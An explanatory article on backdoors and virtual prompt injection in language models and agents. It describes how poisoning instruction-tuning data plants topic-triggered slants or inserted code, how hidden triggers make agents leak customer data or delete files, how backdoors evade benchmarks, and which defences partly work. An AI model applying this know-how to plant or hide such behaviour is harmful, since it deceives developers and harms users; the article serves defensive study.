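# Persistent backdoors and virtual prompt injection in language model agents

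## Backdoors, prompt injection and the making of an agent

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. What the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears is called the target behaviour. In a chatbot, this is a piece of text, such as a slanted answer or a faulty line of code. A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account, so its target behaviour can be an action, such as running a command that sends a file of passwords to a stranger's server. Virtual prompt injection is a kind of backdoor that makes a model respond as if it had received an attacker's instruction that appears nowhere in its input.

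Backdoors and virtual prompt injection matter here largely because of how developers build agents. Many developers start with another organisation's weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), add outside training data, and then train the model further for their own purpose. A backdoor can enter through the weights or the data. Whether it survives the further training and whether the developer would notice it are mostly empirical questions.

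### How developers make an agent

In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes how its own software-engineering agent works. The agent starts with a task and an environment, here a codebase and an isolated container for running code. It takes an action, which consists of one or more tool calls, and gets a response. The model then picks its next action based on the task and all previous actions and responses. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. A full run of actions and responses is a rollout, and a recording of one is a trajectory or trace. Much of the text that the model processes in a rollout comes from files, web pages and command output rather than from the user or the developer.

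*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) divides the making of such an agent into three steps, and an attacker can intervene at each.

The developer first needs a base model, and usually downloads one from a public repository. Cursor used Kimi K2.5, another developer's model with about a trillion parameters. It based its choice on speed, cost and tests of coding knowledge, how well the model kept track of state, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. These tests measure ability, and a backdoored model can do well on them.

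Developers next collect recordings of tasks, called traces. A trace is a list of observations, each paired with the action the agent took next. Developers buy traces from vendors, download them, pay people to produce them, or record a stronger "teacher" model working in the environment.

The third step is fine-tuning, which often has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the actions in the recordings. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a simplified version of this pipeline for software agents. Their simulated developer used 5,000 recordings of successfully solved tasks and trained only on the words the agent had produced, with the task text and tool output as context. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule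 grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Zhan and colleagues gave full credit for fixing the software issue, partial credit for a patch that resembled the reference solution and nothing for no patch. The pipeline varies between companies. Cursor's RL stage adds rewards for things like coding style and communication, and a long stage of continued pretraining on code comes before its short SFT phase.

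"Update" can mean either one small change to the weights or a new release of a product. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), counts only processes that change parameters. These include SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training a small add-on module (an adapter) attached to the main model, but not prompts, examples placed in the context, or retrieved documents. By this definition, downloading a base model or collecting recordings is not an update, but training on each batch of recordings in SFT or graded attempts in RL is. Rewriting an agent's standing instructions or giving it a new tool changes the agent but not its weights. Because a backdoor sits in the weights, only a change to the weights can weaken or strengthen it.

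Updates also continue after release. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result on its evaluation suites and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. One cycle takes about five hours. So an inherited backdoor may go through many rounds of further training while the product is in use, and that training keeps taking in text from outsiders. Learning from outsiders' input is a long-standing concern. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST (2025)) lists real poisoning incidents against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all of them, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on the system continuing to learn from what it received.

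### Trigger and target behaviour

Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with two branches. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $t$ is the trigger, then

$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ is in } o, \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious policy and $\pi^{\star}$ the normal one. The formula has an "if" in it, but the model contains no separate switch that an inspector could look for. One set of weights does both jobs.

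The second branch is as much a part of the definition as the first. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which further fine-tuning makes a model refuse too little or too much across many inputs, without a trigger. Broad testing usually reveals drift. The first branch is looser than it looks, since a trigger can be a long template, a topic or a change of language as well as a fixed string. The survey treats triggers as a class of conditional patterns.

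Neural-network backdoors started with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures. They then retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, and it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the idea to pretrained language models that a victim downloads and fine-tunes. After fine-tuning, a rare keyword still made the model classify nearly all negative film reviews as positive in most of their settings. Their best variant scored 93.1% on clean text, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model.

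### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can produce the same bad action as a backdoor, and the two are easy to confuse from the outside. In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the model's restrictions or original instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user, and called this second kind of attack indirect prompt injection. When a model retrieves web pages or emails, anyone who can write to those sources can insert instructions for it to read. In one of their tests, instructions hidden from human visitors to a web page affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when its browser sidebar read the page.

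| | Where is the instruction stored? | Who supplies it? | Could a reader of the input see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | In the user's message | The user | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | In a web page, email, file or tool output | Someone who can write to that source | Yes, in the raw text the model receives, though perhaps not on the page as a person views it |
| Backdoor | In the model's weights | Someone who influenced the training | No. At most the reader sees the trigger, which can look harmless |

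The difference in the last column has the largest practical consequences. An investigator with complete logs of an agent's input can, in principle, find an injected command in them. With a backdoor, the log contains only the trigger, which was a short comment in a line of code in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues and can be an ordinary question about some topic in virtual prompt injection. The two attacks also differ in what they require and how long they last. Greshake and colleagues note that injection takes less skill than earlier attacks on models and almost no control over the model. A backdoor requires some access to the training process, but it is then present in every copy of the weights, while an indirect injection stops working once someone takes down the page.

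The line between backdoors and prompt injection isn't perfectly sharp. A trigger can reach an agent by the same route as an indirect injection, such as a repository file, and training can turn an injection into a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues exposed a teacher agent to injected instructions while it recorded tasks, then fine-tuned a student model on the recordings. Before fine-tuning, the injected text worked on the student 17% of the time on τ-Bench, a benchmark of tool use, and 41% of the time on WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation. Afterwards, it worked 100% and about 92% of the time, respectively. Some of that final success reflects the student's existing susceptibility to injection and the rest was learned, a distinction that is possible only because the researchers also tested the student before fine-tuning.

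### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers use two rates to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it occurs. Ordinary task success is the share of benchmark tasks the agent completes, a separate figure with names such as "resolved rate" or "task success rate".

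Here is a worked example, with numbers from Zhan and colleagues. They took 100 partly completed software tasks, each from a different problem, and made two versions of each, one with the trigger and one without. The model, a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a backdoor built to last, produced one continuation for each version. A continuation counted only if it contained a properly formed tool call with the malicious command, so merely mentioning the command in prose did not count. After the developer's SFT the target behaviour occurred in 74 of the 100 triggered versions, so

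$$\text{ASR} = \frac{74}{100} = 74\%.$$

On the clean versions it occurred in none, at every point where the researchers checked during the RL stage that followed:

$$\text{FTR} = \frac{0}{100} = 0\%.$$

With only a hundred trials, the usual 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82%, and a model with a true FTR of 3% would still show zero false triggers in about one test out of twenty.

Now suppose a developer runs only the clean half. The result is 0 out of 100, which is what an untouched model would give. More generally, if a share $q$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, the tester sees the target behaviour at a rate of

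$$q \cdot \text{ASR} + (1-q) \cdot \text{FTR}.$$

If the developer tests all 200 versions, half of them triggered, the attack succeeds in 37% of tests, which would be hard to miss. With $q = 0$, no test contains the trigger and the rate is zero however high the ASR is. A bigger test suite helps very little. If the trigger appeared by chance in one input out of 10,000, the developer would need about 13,500 tests to expect to see the attack succeed once.

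Benchmark scores can even reassure the developer of a backdoored model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the original clean 7B model solved none. The backdoored model solved 3 when the developer received it, 23 after SFT and 27 after RL. To the developer, this looks like successful training. Gu and colleagues had included the same problem in their threat model, in which the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data meets a threshold, so the attacker must first produce a model that meets it.

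Ordinary testing can still help, because planting a backdoor can damage a model's other abilities. Zhan and colleagues' insertion cut the number of issues a 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20, and a developer with trustworthy scores for the clean original would surely ask why. The long-lasting 7B backdoor also had an FTR of 5% before the developer had trained the model. The measured rate was zero by the RL stage, so developers may no longer be able to catch a stray activation once they have trained the model further.

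Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) across papers is risky because the papers measure different things. Zhan and colleagues score a single continuation from a prepared starting point, while Boisvert and colleagues count the share of whole tasks in which the agent performs the malicious action. Kurita and colleagues use a "label flip rate", the share of inputs pushed into the attacker's chosen class.

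### Who can inspect what

A model supplier knows how it trained the weights and, if it is the attacker, knows the trigger, but it doesn't control what happens next. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what kind of work the agent will do and what software connects the model to its tools, but never sees the developer's training data.

A data supplier usually sees little beyond its own recordings, but that is enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker in Boisvert and colleagues' study needs to know which observations the agent receives and which actions its environment accepts, but doesn't need access to the weights or the details of the training run. The owner of a website that a teacher agent visits can be a data supplier in this sense without dealing with the developer. Users of a product that learns from their sessions can also be data suppliers.

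The developer is in the best position to look for a backdoor. It holds the weights, its own fine-tuning data and the agent's logs, and it can run any test it likes. But it generally can't see the data behind a base model it downloaded, and it doesn't know which trigger to test. The weights are of limited help because nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its parameters. NIST says that methods for inspecting models generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, so triggers defined by meaning would be a challenge for them. It also lists robustness to poisoned models from the supply chain as a critical open problem.

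Users see their own requests, the agent's answers and, in some products, a list of its actions. They can catch the target behaviour when they see it, but they cannot check the weights or the training data and have to rely on the developer for both. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) mostly treat the developer as a victim, but they note that a developer who wanted to sway public opinion could be the one to plant the backdoor. Such a developer would have a reason to prefer a backdoor to a hidden instruction in the prompt, because users might extract the instruction or an auditor might find it in the logs.

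## Virtual prompt injection: an instruction stored in the weights

Virtual prompt injection (VPI) trains the effect of an instruction into a model's weights. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the attack, define it by two choices that the attacker makes. One is the trigger scenario, a class of requests described by meaning, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The other is the virtual prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. If $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests that fit the trigger scenario, $p$ is the virtual prompt, and $x \oplus p$ is a request $x$ with the virtual prompt joined to it, then the attacker wants a model $M$ for which

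$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t, \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the main example, the virtual prompt is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the backdoored model is meant to answer as if the request had ended with that sentence, although neither the user nor any software added it. If the user asks about a different politician, the model is meant to answer normally.

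The definition describes the attacker's goal. In practice, a backdoored model follows the virtual prompt on only some requests in the trigger scenario. The attack affects ordinary users who happen to ask about the topic. Unlike someone using prompt injection, the attacker has nothing left to do after training.

### How a model learns an instruction it never sees

Yan and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning the data for instruction tuning, the supervised training that teaches a model to answer requests. Their attacker can add a small number of examples but cannot control the training algorithm or the running model. To make the examples, they collected varied requests that fit the trigger scenario and had a teacher model answer each one with the virtual prompt attached. They then removed the virtual prompt and paired each answer with the original request. An example might pair a plain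 question about the health care plan with an answer that dwells on the plan's faults.

Training changes the model's weights so that each answer becomes more probable given its request. A single slanted answer has little effect. But across many varied examples, the requests share only a topic and the answers share only a slant, so the easiest way to make all of those answers more probable is to tie the slant to the topic. The clean examples in the rest of the data preserve the model's other behaviour. As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same requests with ordinary answers, and the sentiment of its answers barely changed. The effect therefore comes from the slanted answers rather than from extra training on the topic.

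The phrase "an instruction stored in the weights" is a bit loose. The model has learned to act as if it had been given the attacker's instruction, but these experiments don't show that the weights contain the instruction itself in a readable form.

Logs of affected conversations therefore contain only normal questions and unflattering answers. The training data doesn't contain the virtual prompt or a description of the trigger scenario either, so searching it for suspicious commands would find nothing. An investigator has to judge the answers themselves, perhaps by comparing them with a clean model's. After reading the responses, Yan and colleagues concluded that people would struggle to identify the bias without consulting outside sources.

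### The same technique used openly

Developers use a very similar procedure, called context distillation, for legitimate purposes. A long prompt that accompanies every request takes up space in the model's limited context window and costs computation each time. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a way to train the prompt's effect into the model by minimising

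$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $p_0(X \mid C)$ is the original model's distribution over texts $X$ when it can see the prompt, and $p_\theta(X)$ is the distribution of the model in training, which can't see it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. Written out, it is

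$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_0(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\log p_0(X \mid C)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_0(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\log p_\theta(X)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can lower the loss only through the second, by making the text that the prompted model would write more probable without the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on samples of that text does roughly the same thing. VPI is this kind of fine-tuning with the virtual prompt in place of $C$. Its examples come only from the trigger scenario, and in the main experiments the teacher is a stronger model.

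Later work on context distillation makes the resemblance even clearer. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a teacher copy of a model reasons step by step before answering, and a student copy of the same model learns to give the final answer directly. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own responses without the context, and training moves it towards a teacher that has the context. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts the process as successful if the model behaves as if the context were present, which is the first branch of the VPI definition with the trigger scenario removed.

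Yan and colleagues also tried a benign version of their method, in which the trigger scenario was reasoning tasks and the virtual prompt was an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, compared with 8.6% when the instruction was in the prompt. A model trained on similar problems with plain answers reached 6.1%, so most of the gain came from the worked reasoning in the examples. A trained-in instruction is therefore not evidence of an attack. VPI is an attack when the instruction serves someone else's purpose and the developer and users don't know about it.

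### What the poisoned examples did to Alpaca

The main experiments used Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on about 52,000 requests and responses generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with poisoned ones, using text-davinci-003 to write those responses too. For sentiment, they tested three topics with 200 new requests each, and ChatGPT rated each response as positive, neutral or negative. They used a milder virtual prompt than the one in the Biden example, asking for a subtly more negative tone where appropriate. For code, the trigger scenario was writing Python, and the target behaviour was to include a harmless line that prints a word. They counted how often the line appeared in answers to 164 programming problems.

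The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target behaviour.

| | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion | Inserted line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca 7B | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean Alpaca 7B with the instruction in its input | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Alpaca 7B poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca 7B poisoned with VPI | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 | 39.6 |
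| Teacher model with the instruction in its input | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 | 95.7 |

The clean model's row shows how many answers are negative without poisoning. Poisoning raised that share by 66 percentage points for OpenAI but only 22 for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained a lot about abortion and little about OpenAI, which was a fairly recent subject, and that a model's attitude is easier to override when it was learned from less text.

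VPI steered the model's sentiment more than the instruction it was meant to imitate. Alpaca isn't very good at following an instruction to slant its answers, but the poisoned examples show it how a more capable teacher model would follow one. The researchers therefore treat the teacher's score as an upper bound. VPI came close to that score on sentiment. It beat the teacher by half a point on Biden, but that is one answer out of 200, well within the margin of error of about seven points either way.

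AutoPoison, the method presented in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), also attaches an attacker's instruction to a request, records a stronger model's response and then discards the instruction. Its examples include promoting a brand and refusing requests with plausible excuses. The poisoned responses still address the original request, so they are hard to spot by eye. Unlike virtual prompt injection, AutoPoison takes its requests from an existing dataset and is meant to affect the model's behavior on all requests. In the comparison here, Yan and colleagues sampled the requests at random. Only 131 of Alpaca's examples are Python questions, so a random 520 would include one or two. This is probably why the model poisoned with AutoPoison never produced the inserted line.

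The code attack fell well short of the teacher. Yan and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model learned from requests to write code but was tested on completing code, the line could appear anywhere in a program, and the line was unrelated to the task. All three make the pattern harder to learn from examples, although the teacher could easily follow the written instruction.

General tests did little to reveal the poisoning. On 218 requests covering many skills, GPT-4 rated the clean model 5.1 out of 10 and the Biden-poisoned model 5.0. The code-poisoned model solved 12.8% of the programming problems, and the clean model solved 9.8%. On questions about Biden, the quality rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The teacher model's rating fell about as much when it was given the instruction explicitly, so the drop seems to come from the slant rather than from damage to the poisoned model.

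Positive steering had a smaller measured effect because there was less room for an increase. The clean model was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of answers, and VPI raised this to 93%. For abortion, VPI raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73%.

### The amount of poison and the size of the model

Sentiment steering worked with far fewer than 520 poisoned examples. With 52, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%, and with 26 it rose to 26%. The effect levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Yan and colleagues think that some requests leave no room for a slant, such as those for a plain fact or a list of the president's achievements. An ASR of 44.5% may therefore be close to the most the virtual prompt could achieve on those test questions. Code injection needed more poisoned data, beginning to work at 0.5% and levelling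 off at 2%.

The effect of model size depended on the attack and the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters weakened code injection but made little difference to negative steering. They suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring training data that looks like noise, such as an irrelevant line of code.

For models of up to 65 billion parameters, small adapters were trained instead of all the weights. In the poisoned models, negative answers about Biden rose with size, from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion, and those about abortion rose from 16% to 28%. The clean models stayed near their starting levels, so a larger model isn't a defence against this kind of steering. But these are all 2023 models from one family, so the results are weak evidence of how today's far more capable models would respond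 to the same data.

### When the trigger is the topic itself

Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that VPI is strictly "targeted poisoning" and that they use the term "backdoor" loosely. In most backdoor attacks, the trigger is something added to the input, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rare word in a review, and removing it would leave the input's meaning intact. In VPI, the trigger is the topic of the request, so a filter that removed every mention of Biden from questions about him would make them useless.

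Using an ordinary topic or request as the trigger has two practical consequences that matter more than the name, and one of them helps defenders. A tester is very unlikely to type an attacker's secret string by chance but might well ask about a president or request some Python. The share $q$ of test inputs that contain the trigger, from the testing formula given earlier, can therefore be well above zero without anyone planning it. In principle, a broad evaluation of political bias could expose an attack triggered by questions about a prominent politician.

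A planted slant is also hard for an auditor to identify because it can look like an ordinary one. Clean Alpaca gave negative answers on 35.5% of questions about Donald Trump and 52.2% of questions about censorship. An auditor who saw those figures next to the poisoned model's 44.5% for Biden could not tell from the percentages which one an attacker had caused. If the trigger is a secret string, the auditor can delete it and see whether the behaviour stops. The closest equivalent for a topic is to compare it with similar topics, but people may disagree about how a fair model should treat two politicians.

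The model also has to learn the boundary of a trigger scenario from examples, so the backdoor could leak into related topics. Yan and colleagues checked nine related or contrasting topics for each target and found only slight effects. Poisoning on Biden raised negative answers about Kamala Harris by 1.5 points, and the largest leak, from OpenAI to DeepMind, was 5.3 points. The Python attack put its line into 3% of answers to Java questions. These figures serve as a false triggering rate (FTR), but they cover only the topics the researchers chose. A more complicated trigger scenario might also be harder to learn, but the researchers say they didn't study this systematically.

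### Defences in the original study

The more successful defence filtered the data before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each training example and kept only those above a threshold. Poisoned examples may score low because the virtual prompt has been removed from them, and without it a hostile response to a request for analysis can look like a poor answer. In four of the seven attacks tested (code injection, negative steering on Biden and on OpenAI, and positive steering on OpenAI), the effect fell to about what the virtual prompt does to a clean model. It fell less in the other three.

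The filter kept about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, so a developer using it would lose more than four-fifths of the data. Judging by the reported share of poison in what was left, about 14 of the 520 poisoned examples got through for negative steering on Biden, and about 106 for positive steering. In the positive case, the filter kept roughly 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, so it was no better than chance at picking out the poison, and the poisoning rate went up slightly. This may be because a flattering answer about a politician doesn't look like a bad answer.

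The 14 examples that got through the filter made up 0.15% of the remaining data, a larger share than the 0.1% that had produced 40% negative answers in the unfiltered set, yet the attack mostly failed. There were fewer of them in absolute terms, and a quality filter probably lets through the least slanted examples. Either could explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

An attacker who expects a filter can also make the poisoned data harder to detect. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher model secretly instructed to favour a target wrote short answers. Two filters removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, but the remaining data could still poison a model trained on it.

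A debiasing instruction at run time was much less effective. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence to each request that asked for an accurate and unbiased response. On Alpaca, it had almost no effect on sentiment and gave only partial protection against the inserted code. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison gpt-3.5-turbo, a stronger commercial model of the time. On that model, the same sentence reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above a clean model's 0.5%. A model that follows instructions better may respond more to a corrective one, although this is a single comparison on one topic. A developer would also need to suspect a slant before using this defense.

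Another approach, described in an appendix, is to add clean examples on the attacked topic. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, adding clean Biden examples equal to another 1% of the data reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. For Python, the rate of the inserted line fell from 17.1% with the Python examples already in Alpaca's data to 1.2% when clean examples made up 1% of the data. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can cover the popular programming languages this way but can't cover every controversial subject. The developer also wouldn't know which subjects needed covering.

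### Later tests

Researchers now use VPI as a standard test case, but the name doesn't always refer to the same attack. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares several backdoor attacks on several models. Its overview classifies VPI as having a topic trigger, but in its experiments the trigger is a single phrase that names a topic and comes before every instruction, which makes the attack an ordinary fixed-string backdoor. The results don't show whether the model would misbehave when a user brought up the topic in other words.

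With that reservation, the fixed-phrase version worked very well when the target behaviour was a refusal. The ASR was 91% to 99% on two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the models refused in less than 1% of cases without the phrase. It was much less consistent at steering sentiment, with an ASR of 13.8% on Llama 2 7B and 81.7% on Llama 2 13B. Li, Huang and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned the poisoned Llama 2 7B on 100 clean examples. Refusals on the VPI phrase fell from 99% to 11.2%, while refusals on another attack's single-word trigger fell only from 94.5% to 70.1%.

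Other researchers have studied VPI or similar attacks. *FedGraph* (2026) includes VPI among five test attacks on federated fine-tuning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, includes a backdoor that makes a model respond negatively whenever the conversation is about one named person. This is effectively VPI, though the paper doesn't call it that.

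The closest retest is by Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They used the original topics and data with a real topic trigger, on Llama-2-7b-chat. Their attacker is the organisation that builds the model, so it can poison anywhere from 5% to all of the data. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.45 is therefore an average intensity and can't be compared with Yan's 44.5%, which is a share of answers.

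The clean model scored 0.13 on every topic. At 5% poisoning, VPI raised this to 0.45 for Biden, 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.25 for abortion. Ranked by their increase over the clean model, the topics were in the same order of difficulty as before. Poisoning all of the data gave similar scores of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.24, which fits the levelling-off in the original study. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at 46%, and positive steering again had very little effect.

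Das and colleagues used answers from GPT-4 in their VPI data, but they also trained models on the same topics with slanted answers from Llama itself. With supervised fine-tuning, these models stayed close to the clean score until the poisoned share reached 100%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, gave less consistent results. Its score for Biden was 0.61 at 5% poisoning but 0.32 at 50%. VPI was still stronger than either method on average, and the researchers think this is because GPT-4's answers were better. If so, the attack depends partly on access to a capable model to write the answers, and that access has become much easier to get since 2023.

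They then tried two removal methods. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that a triggered backdoor disrupts this smoothness. Averaged over topics and poisoning rates, VPI scored 0.37 before CROW and 0.39 after. For OpenAI at full poisoning, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.58. CROW also lowered accuracy on the knowledge test to about 40%. Li, Huang and colleagues had found that CROW cut the fixed-phrase version of VPI to 2.6% on refusals, so a method that works when a fixed phrase triggers a stock refusal may do little when a topic triggers a slanted answer.

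The topic trigger may not be the only cause, because the backdoors that Das and colleagues made from Llama's own answers had topic triggers too. At full poisoning, the ones they planted by supervised fine-tuning were about as strong as VPI, and CROW brought them back to the clean score or slightly below it. CROW also reduced the DPO backdoors to 0.18 or 0.19, still somewhat above the clean score of 0.13. The source or style of the training answers seems to matter as well, though nobody has isolated the reason.

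The other method, CleanGen, did remove the slant. It compares the suspect model's next-word probabilities with those of a reference model and substitutes the reference model's choice where the suspect model's probability is unusually high. VPI's average score fell to 0.14 and accuracy stayed at 46%. CleanGen requires running two models at once. The test also made the defender's task easier by using the same Llama model before poisoning as the reference. A developer who had that model and trusted it could often just use it instead. CleanGen would be more useful to someone who wants abilities that only the suspect model has. The reference would then be a different trusted model, and these results don't show how well CleanGen would work in that case.

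All of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Das and colleagues, writing in 2026, still chose a Llama 2 model because earlier backdoor research had used it so often. That makes the results easier to compare, but we can't tell from these tests how VPI works on current systems.

### Agents and further training

Yan and colleagues tested only single answers from models without tools, and they didn't train a poisoned model further to see whether the backdoor would last. The later studies don't fill these gaps. The short fine-tuning run in *BackdoorLLM* used a fixed phrase as its trigger, and CROW is designed to remove backdoors, unlike the training a developer does to improve a product. There appears to be no published test of VPI with a topic trigger in a tool-using agent, or of whether it survives the supervised and reinforcement learning such an agent normally undergoes, though a recent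 one may exist.

The inserted line of code comes closest to an agent's action. In the experiment it was text in an answer, and a person would have had to run it, but a coding agent may run the code it writes. The definition would also need some adjustment for agents, because $x$ is a user's request, while an agent may first encounter the attacker's topic in a file or web page halfway through a task. The original definition doesn't specify whether the virtual prompt should take effect from that point, or for how many steps.

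Studies of agents have used more conventional triggers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors with string triggers during pretraining, and they survived the later training stages. Topic triggers may not last as well. A developer's clean data will almost never contain an attacker's secret string, so nothing in it directly contradicts the backdoor. But it may well contain plenty of ordinary Python, and the experiments with added clean examples suggest that this would weaken an attack on Python requests. Those examples were in the same training run as the poison, however, and clean data added later might have a different effect. Clean data would not offer even this protection for a topic it rarely covers, such as a small company or a minor politician.

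## How a backdoor gets into an agent

In the VPI experiments, the harm appeared in the poisoned model's answer, where a suspicious reader could look for it. An agent can do harm partway through a task and still return a correct answer. Boisvert and colleagues give the example of a shop's customer service agent that looks up a customer's record to help with an order. The record contains the trigger, a sentence that reads like a routine legal notice. The agent calls a tool that sends the customer's details to an outside server, then finishes the order and replies politely, so the customer has no reason to complain.

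The customer in this example neither typed nor saw the trigger. In the researchers' web experiments, the trigger was in a hidden element of a page. Browsers don't display this element, but the agent works from a text outline of the page that includes it.

An agent's tools also limit the attacker. The software around the agent rejects commands it doesn't recognise, so the attacker has to pick a target behaviour from the actions the agent can already take. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that if the agent can't contact outside servers, an attacker could have it delete data, change permissions or email information out through an approved account.

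The attack is also harder to notice when the malicious action fits into the task. In one test, the researchers trained a web agent to visit the attacker's website when it met the trigger. The agent visited the site in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them, since leaving the original site usually ruins the task. Agents trained on the same share of poisoned data to leak the user's goal leaked it in 91% to 98% of tasks and completed 14% to 16%.

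### Where the trigger is and what it changes

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, classify agent backdoors by the location of the trigger and by what the backdoor changes. (They are a different group from Yan and colleagues, who introduced VPI.) They describe an agent that writes out a thought before each action. If $q$ is the user's request, $a_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that comes back, then

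$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(a_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over possible next steps, $a_{<i}$ and $o_{<i}$ are the earlier steps and observations, and $O$ is the environment. The model reads both the request and the observations, so the trigger can be in either. The target behaviour can change the model's last output, which is the final answer, or only the steps before it.

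If a backdoor changes the result, Yang and colleagues call it a query attack when the trigger is in the request and an observation attack when the trigger is in an observation. If it changes only the intermediate steps, they call it a thought attack, wherever the trigger is. In the table, the leak from the customer's record is an example from Boisvert and colleagues, and the other examples are from Yang and colleagues.

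| | Changes the final result | Changes only the steps on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the request | When a user asks for sneakers, the agent searches only for one brand | When a user asks for a translation, the agent always uses one particular service |
| Trigger in an observation | The agent buys one brand whenever it appears in the search results | After reading a customer's record, the agent sends it to an outside server and then completes the order |

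The target behaviour doesn't have to start at once. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete one file from a folder. The agent opens the folder and lists its contents as usual, then deletes everything in it. Someone who checked only the first few steps would find nothing wrong.

The researchers built the two shopping backdoors into Llama 2 7B. The training set covered six kinds of agent task and included about 350 clean recordings of shopping. They added up to 50 poisoned recordings, which GPT-4 wrote with an extra instruction to favour the brand. The table gives the attack's success rate on 100 new requests for sneakers.

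| Poisoned recordings | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 73 | 49 |
| 30 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 78 |

The trigger was harder to learn when it was in the search results. The clean agent's figure was 9%, presumably because the favoured brand is sometimes a reasonable choice anyway.

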